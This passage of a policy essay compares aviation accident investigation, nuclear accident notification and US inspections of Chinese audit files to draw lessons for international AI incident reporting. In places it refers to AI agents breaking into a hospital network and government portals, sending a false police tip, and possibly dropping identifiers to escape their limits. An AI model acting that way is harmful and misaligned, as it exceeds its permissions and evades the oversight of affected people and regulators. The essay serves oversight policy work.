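Annex 13 also covers near misses. It defines a "serious incident" as one in which an accident was highly probable, and ICAO notes that a serious incident differs from an accident only in its result. If the aircraft weighs more than 2,250 kilograms, the state where the incident occurred must investigate. AI laws rarely require companies even to report near misses.

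The annex has two weaknesses. First, Article 26 binds a state to ICAO's procedure only "so far as its laws permit", and a state may depart from the annex's standards if it notifies ICAO. Second, if the state of occurrence does nothing, another state may ask to take over and may proceed if it gets no reply within 30 days. That state gains no right to visit the site or collect evidence there, so it must rely on the information it already has.

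### Findings without blame

The sole objective of an Annex 13 investigation is to prevent accidents. Courts can still assign blame, but only in separate proceedings, and the investigators' most sensitive records are kept out of those proceedings by default. These records include witness statements, cockpit voice recordings and the investigators' own analysis and opinions. A national authority may release one only if it decides the benefit outweighs the likely harm to future investigations. ICAO's reason is that people who expect their words to be used against them may stop talking to investigators.

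In aviation, the state leading an accident investigation must publish its final report, within 12 months if possible. If the report takes longer, the state must issue a progress statement on each anniversary of the accident. Under the edition of Annex 13 in force since November 2024, investigators should also publish the established facts within 30 days if the accident has drawn unusual public attention (summarised in IFALPA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance*, 2026).

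States that take part in an investigation see a draft of the report first. They have 30 days to comment, which they can extend to 60; the period used to be 60 days. If the lead state rejects a comment, it attaches the comment to the report. This right of reply is better for readers than the redaction right OpenAI had over METR's report. A company that thinks an investigator has misread its logs could explain why in an appendix, and readers could compare the two accounts. A developer would still need some way to keep real trade secrets out of the report, but it wouldn't need the final say over the conclusions.

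The states' representatives may not reveal the progress or findings of an investigation without the lead state's consent. This resembles originator control, except that representatives may still report to their own governments so that those governments can take safety measures. If B learned in this way how the agent had entered the hospital, it could fix the same weakness in its own hospitals without first asking C. If the lead state publishes nothing for too long, another participant may ask to release the safety issues itself. It should go ahead if the lead state doesn't answer within 30 days, but not if the lead state refuses.

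American aviation has a separate channel for reporting mistakes that investigators would otherwise not hear about. Pilots and other staff report them to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and the aviation regulator generally cannot use the reports to punish anyone. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) puts the total at more than two million reports since 1975.

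They also found that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, because the two goals call for opposite designs. A company will write more candidly to an office that can't fine it than to one that can. California keeps the two functions close together, since its emergency office may pass a developer's incident report to the attorney general, who can seek penalties. Aviation's approach would be to use two offices, separated by a legal barrier. The disadvantage for the hospital is that its lawyers couldn't use the most candid account of the break-in.

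### Military aircraft

The Chicago Convention applies only to civil aircraft. Article 3 excludes aircraft used in military, customs and police services, so when an air force jet crashes abroad, no state has a right under Annex 13 to join the investigation. The exclusion depends on how the aircraft is being used, so a plane that is covered when it carries tourists is excluded when it carries troops.

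Military aircraft escape foreign investigators, but the same article forbids them and other state aircraft to fly over another country without its authorisation. The EU's AI Act and the American state laws have national-security exclusions but no equivalent restriction, so a military agent can fall outside their reporting rules without any duty under those laws to stay out of C's networks.

Secrecy can also affect a civil investigation when armed forces caused the crash. In January 2020 Iranian forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Because the aircraft was civil, Annex 13 applied, and Iran, as the state of occurrence, led the investigation into its own forces' actions. Iranian officials denied for three days that a missile was responsible. They admitted it after people published videos of the strike and several foreign governments said their intelligence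 pointed to a missile. The annex entitled Ukraine to take part in the investigation, but evidence outside Iran's control probably did more to bring about the admission.

### Nuclear accidents after Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet Union did not announce this publicly until the evening of 28 April, after radiation had set off alarms at a nuclear plant in Sweden more than 1,000 kilometres away. By then, other governments had lost more than two days in which they could have begun checking milk and vegetables.

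Five months after the Chernobyl explosion, states adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986), which took effect a month later. Article 2 requires a state to notify "forthwith" any country that an accident may physically affect, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The duty covers accidents involving private companies under the state's jurisdiction as well as its own facilities. It applies once a release of radioactive material has happened or is likely, if the release could cross a border and matter for another state's safety.

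The notice must give the nature of the accident, its time and, where appropriate, its exact location. The state then sends further information as it obtains it, including the quantity of material, the weather and the measures taken outside the plant. It has to give the cause only so far as it is relevant to the release across the border. A neighbour can therefore learn what it needs to protect its people without receiving the reactor's design. The neighbour may use the information freely unless the sender gave it in confidence.

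Each state must also name a contact point that is available at all times. With such a contact point, OpenAI would not have had to send its warning for Services Australia to a public mailbox. No contact point has yet been announced for the planned US-China channel for AI incidents.

Under the treaty, the state that has the accident decides whether a release could matter abroad. The treaty sets no fines and provides no inspectors to check that decision. Another state can take a dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but any state may opt out of both when it joins.

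The list of facilities and activities that trigger the duty to notify does not include nuclear weapons. Under Article 3, states "may" notify others of accidents outside the list, but they don't have to. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have declared that they would report weapons accidents voluntarily, so each could still choose not to. But the list does include "any nuclear reactor wherever located", with no exception for a reactor in a submarine. This treaty classifies accidents by the equipment involved, while aviation's classifies them by how the equipment is used. Applied to AI, the nuclear approach would cover a frontier model even when an army runs it. Armies would resist that, though many of them accepted it for reactors.

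States' record of reporting nuclear accidents since the 1986 notification treaty is uneven. Japan began reporting to the IAEA within hours of the tsunami that wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, but the disaster was already on television worldwide. In the autumn of 2017, stations across Europe measured a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that its facilities were the source, and no state reported an accident. The levels in Europe were too low to endanger health, so a government could argue that the treaty required no notice. In August 2019, an explosion at a Russian weapons test site killed five nuclear specialists and briefly raised radiation in a nearby city. Several Russian stations in the network that monitors nuclear tests then stopped sending data.

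The three cases suggest that the treaty works best when an accident is impossible to hide. Physical evidence abroad also limits how long a false account can last, though the ruthenium case shows that it can't force a government to admit what happened. Three cases are too few to estimate an average delay, and any average would leave out small releases that no foreign station measured.

### Chinese audit files and American stock exchanges

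Other countries can detect a nuclear accident by its radiation, but audit papers give off no comparable signal. When the United States wanted to see audit files in China, it had to find another way to apply pressure.

After the Enron fraud, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms, including foreign ones, that audit companies listed on American exchanges. Its inspectors read a firm's working papers, which record what the auditor checked and found. But Chinese rules from 2009 required the working papers for overseas listings to stay in China, and a securities law revised in 2019 barred people from giving such documents to foreigners without official approval. Chinese officials argued that the papers could contain state secrets. That concern had some basis for a state oil company or a firm that holds data on hundreds of millions of people,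 but the rules also covered companies such as coffee chains. For more than a decade, the PCAOB could not fully inspect the firms that audited these companies.

In 2020 the Chinese coffee chain Luckin Coffee admitted that it had invented about $300 million of sales. That December Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. Under the act, if the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) declared three years in a row that a foreign government was preventing it from inspecting audit firms, the affected companies' shares could no longer trade in the United States. The PCAOB made its first such declaration about mainland China and Hong Kong in December 2021, and around 200 companies were at risk of a trading ban.

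The PCAOB and Chinese authorities signed an agreement on 26 August 2022 that gave the PCAOB sole discretion to choose which firms and audits to inspect. Its staff could see complete, unredacted working papers and interview anyone involved. Inspectors could read some material, such as personal data, but not take it away. Chinese officials would transfer the documents and take part in the interviews, which may have made some witnesses careful. On paper, these interview rights are still better than those Apollo Research got from OpenAI.

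The first inspections took place in Hong Kong that autumn and involved more than 30 staff over nine weeks. The PCAOB published the results in May 2023. A deficient audit here is one in which the firm signed its opinion without having gathered enough evidence to support it.

| Firm | Audits inspected | Audits with such a deficiency |
|---|---|---|
| KPMG Huazhen, mainland China | 4 | 4 (100%) |
| PwC Hong Kong | 4 | 3 (75%) |

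Across all the firms the PCAOB inspected in 2022, about 40% of the audits reviewed had deficiencies. If each of the eight audits had independently faced a 40% chance of a deficiency, seven or more would have failed less than 1% of the time, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. But inspectors pick risky audits, and the PCAOB said it often finds many faults in a firm's first inspection. A deficiency also doesn't mean that the client's accounts were wrong. The figures do show that a long period without inspection had left faults in the audits that outsiders could not have detected from the published accounts.

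The inspection reports don't name the audited companies. By law, the PCAOB also keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls confidential unless the firm fails to fix them within a year, which gives the firm a strong incentive to do so in time. Two weeks before the agreement, PetroChina and four other large state-owned companies announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange, citing costs and low trading volumes, among other reasons. Their exit took some of China's most sensitive companies out of the inspectors' reach, which shows that pressure through market access works only on companies that want to stay in the market.

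### What carries over to AI

| Regime | What made disclosure happen | What stays secret | Does it carry over to AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Treaty duty, wreckage on foreign soil, a shared interest in preventing the next crash | Most testimony and cockpit recordings; military crashes | The procedure does, but there is no wreckage |
| Nuclear power | Radiation that neighbours can measure, then a treaty duty | Information given in confidence; weapons accidents, unless a state volunteers them | Fast notice and permanent contacts do; outside measurement does only partly |
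| Financial audit | The threat of losing American investors | Clients' names, some criticism of the audit firms, the files of companies that left | Yes, for a government with a large enough market |

The biggest difference between an air crash and the hospital case is who holds the evidence. After a crash, C has the wreckage and A has the engineers who know how the aircraft works. Neither can easily find the cause alone, so each has something to offer the other. In the hospital case, the developer already has the logs and the chain of thought and needs little from C beyond an account of the damage. A treaty could still require A to share the records, but C would have little to bargain with if A refused.

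An AI agent leaves traces on other people's servers, as Chernobyl left radioactive material in Sweden. Swedish scientists could tell from the mixture of elements that the material came from a damaged reactor and not a bomb test. But the agent's traces in Australia's Medicare portal gave no such clue to their origin.

Aviation addresses part of this problem with registration marks. Under the Chicago Convention, every aircraft on an international flight carries them, and a state must tell any other state on request who owns an aircraft on its register. A similar register for AI agents could have helped the moderator of the German wiki. Developers could attach a signed identifier to their agents' outgoing traffic, and a public register could match each identifier to a company and a telephone number. The developer's network equipment would have to add the identifier, because an agent trying to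 escape its limits might drop it. An agent that got around the equipment would still be anonymous. The identifiers would help most with careless agents, which seems to describe the one that sent the false police tip.

Independent traces also make it possible to estimate how many aviation incidents go unreported. A study of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife estimated that 91% reached the regulator's database (cited in a longer version of Wei and Heim 2025). Air-traffic staff supplied 7% of the entries and added details to another 7% that came from other sources. Nobody can yet estimate what share of AI incidents is reported, and the earlier calculation about a developer's silence depended on that number.

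Flight recorders are a better model for AI than wreckage would be. International rules require aircraft to carry them, so the record exists before anyone knows there will be an accident. None of the AI reporting laws discussed earlier requires developers to keep an equivalent record of each agent's run. A rule requiring them to keep such records, and to store digital fingerprints of the records outside the company, would serve much of the same purpose. The rule would also have to specify how long to keep the records. The Chinese audit dispute lasted for years, and inspectors could read old files only because American rules require audit firms to keep them for seven years.

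Even with a complete log, investigators might disagree about what caused an incident. A metallurgist can usually tell a crack that grew over thousands of flights from one that opened in the crash, and a second laboratory can check the finding. AI investigators have no comparable routine. Wei and Heim report that the field has not agreed on how to classify incidents, investigate them or judge a repair, and that the records that would help are often unavailable. OpenAI and METR studied overlapping transcripts of the same attack and still stressed different motives. Before a treaty gives such findings much weight, two teams should study the same transcripts independently to test whether they name the same cause. If they don't, other governments would have little basis for choosing between a report from C's investigators and a rebuttal from A's.

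Air crashes and reactor accidents also happen at a particular place and time, while some harms from AI do not. Gomez and colleagues call continuing harms spread thinly over many people "standing conditions". Their example is OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. No single conversation would justify calling in investigators. Banks have the same problem with fraud, which never stops, so they set a tolerable level of loss and raise the alarm when losses exceed it. Gomez and colleagues want AI developers to monitor standing conditions in a similar way. Companies would first have to measure the same thing, and OpenAI and Anthropic currently use different categories.

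The American law on Chinese audits offers the most useful design for a government that can't see a developer's records. Refusing the PCAOB access was enough to start the countdown to a trading ban, even without proof that any company had committed fraud. An AI law could work the same way. A developer that refused investigators access for a set period would lose the right to sell in C, whether or not C could show that the developer's agent had done anything. But C would need a market the developer cared about. The EU has such a market, and a group of smaller countries might if they acted together. The ban would also hurt any hospital system that depended on the developer's model, so the developer might reasonably doubt that C would impose it. The period would also have to be short, since three years is far too long to wait for a log that the developer may soon delete.

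Brundage and colleagues want to borrow a different part of the American system by creating a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. The government would approve its standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would inspect the work of a group like METR rather than the developer. For example, it could have checked how many of the AI-written analyses METR's team verified by hand. But the records stayed at OpenAI, so the inspectors would also have needed OpenAI's permission, or a law that made permission unnecessary. If the developer were abroad, the inspectors could face the same secrecy rules that stopped the PCAOB.

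### How much the comparison can prove

The evidence is too weak to conclude that aviation became safe because its investigators don't assign blame, or that AI would become safe the same way. Better engines, radar and training also made aircraft safer, and countries that investigate accidents well tend to do other things well.

Wei and Heim studied nine American industries, including dams, pesticides and healthcare, chosen because they had robust reporting systems. Even if most of the nine protect people who report, this doesn't establish that protection made the systems robust, because failed systems may have protected people too. At least one disappointing system did. The American railway regulator copied aviation's confidential scheme and also had NASA run it, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. A good design was evidently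 not enough. Wei and Heim doubt that it would be enough in AI either, because developers compete over the details that others would need to learn from, and they have almost none of the labour unions that help run some of aviation's other reporting programmes.

The audit dispute provides somewhat better evidence about the effect of pressure. The same two governments had argued over the same secrecy rules for more than a decade, and they settled 20 months after Congress threatened to remove the companies from American exchanges. The threat is the most natural explanation, but there are others. The Luckin fraud had embarrassed Chinese regulators, China's economy was slowing, and the departure of the state-owned companies made an agreement less risky for Beijing. A single before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of these factors.

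Comparing many similar places can test the effect of disclosure rules much better than comparing aviation with AI. Wei and Heim cite research by Kesari on American states, which adopted different rules for reporting data breaches. Where companies had to report to the state attorney general, consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average. Some states had exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that began requiring reports in such cases, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. However, states that change their laws may differ from the others in ways a researcher can't fully correct for.

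A similar study of AI may soon be possible, because California, New York and the EU have different thresholds and deadlines. The difficulty will be choosing what to measure. Kesari could count complaints from consumers, who had no reason to hide a theft. Under a stricter law, developers would file more incident reports even if incidents had fallen, so the study would need counts from hospitals, website owners and other affected parties, taken the same way before and after the law changed.
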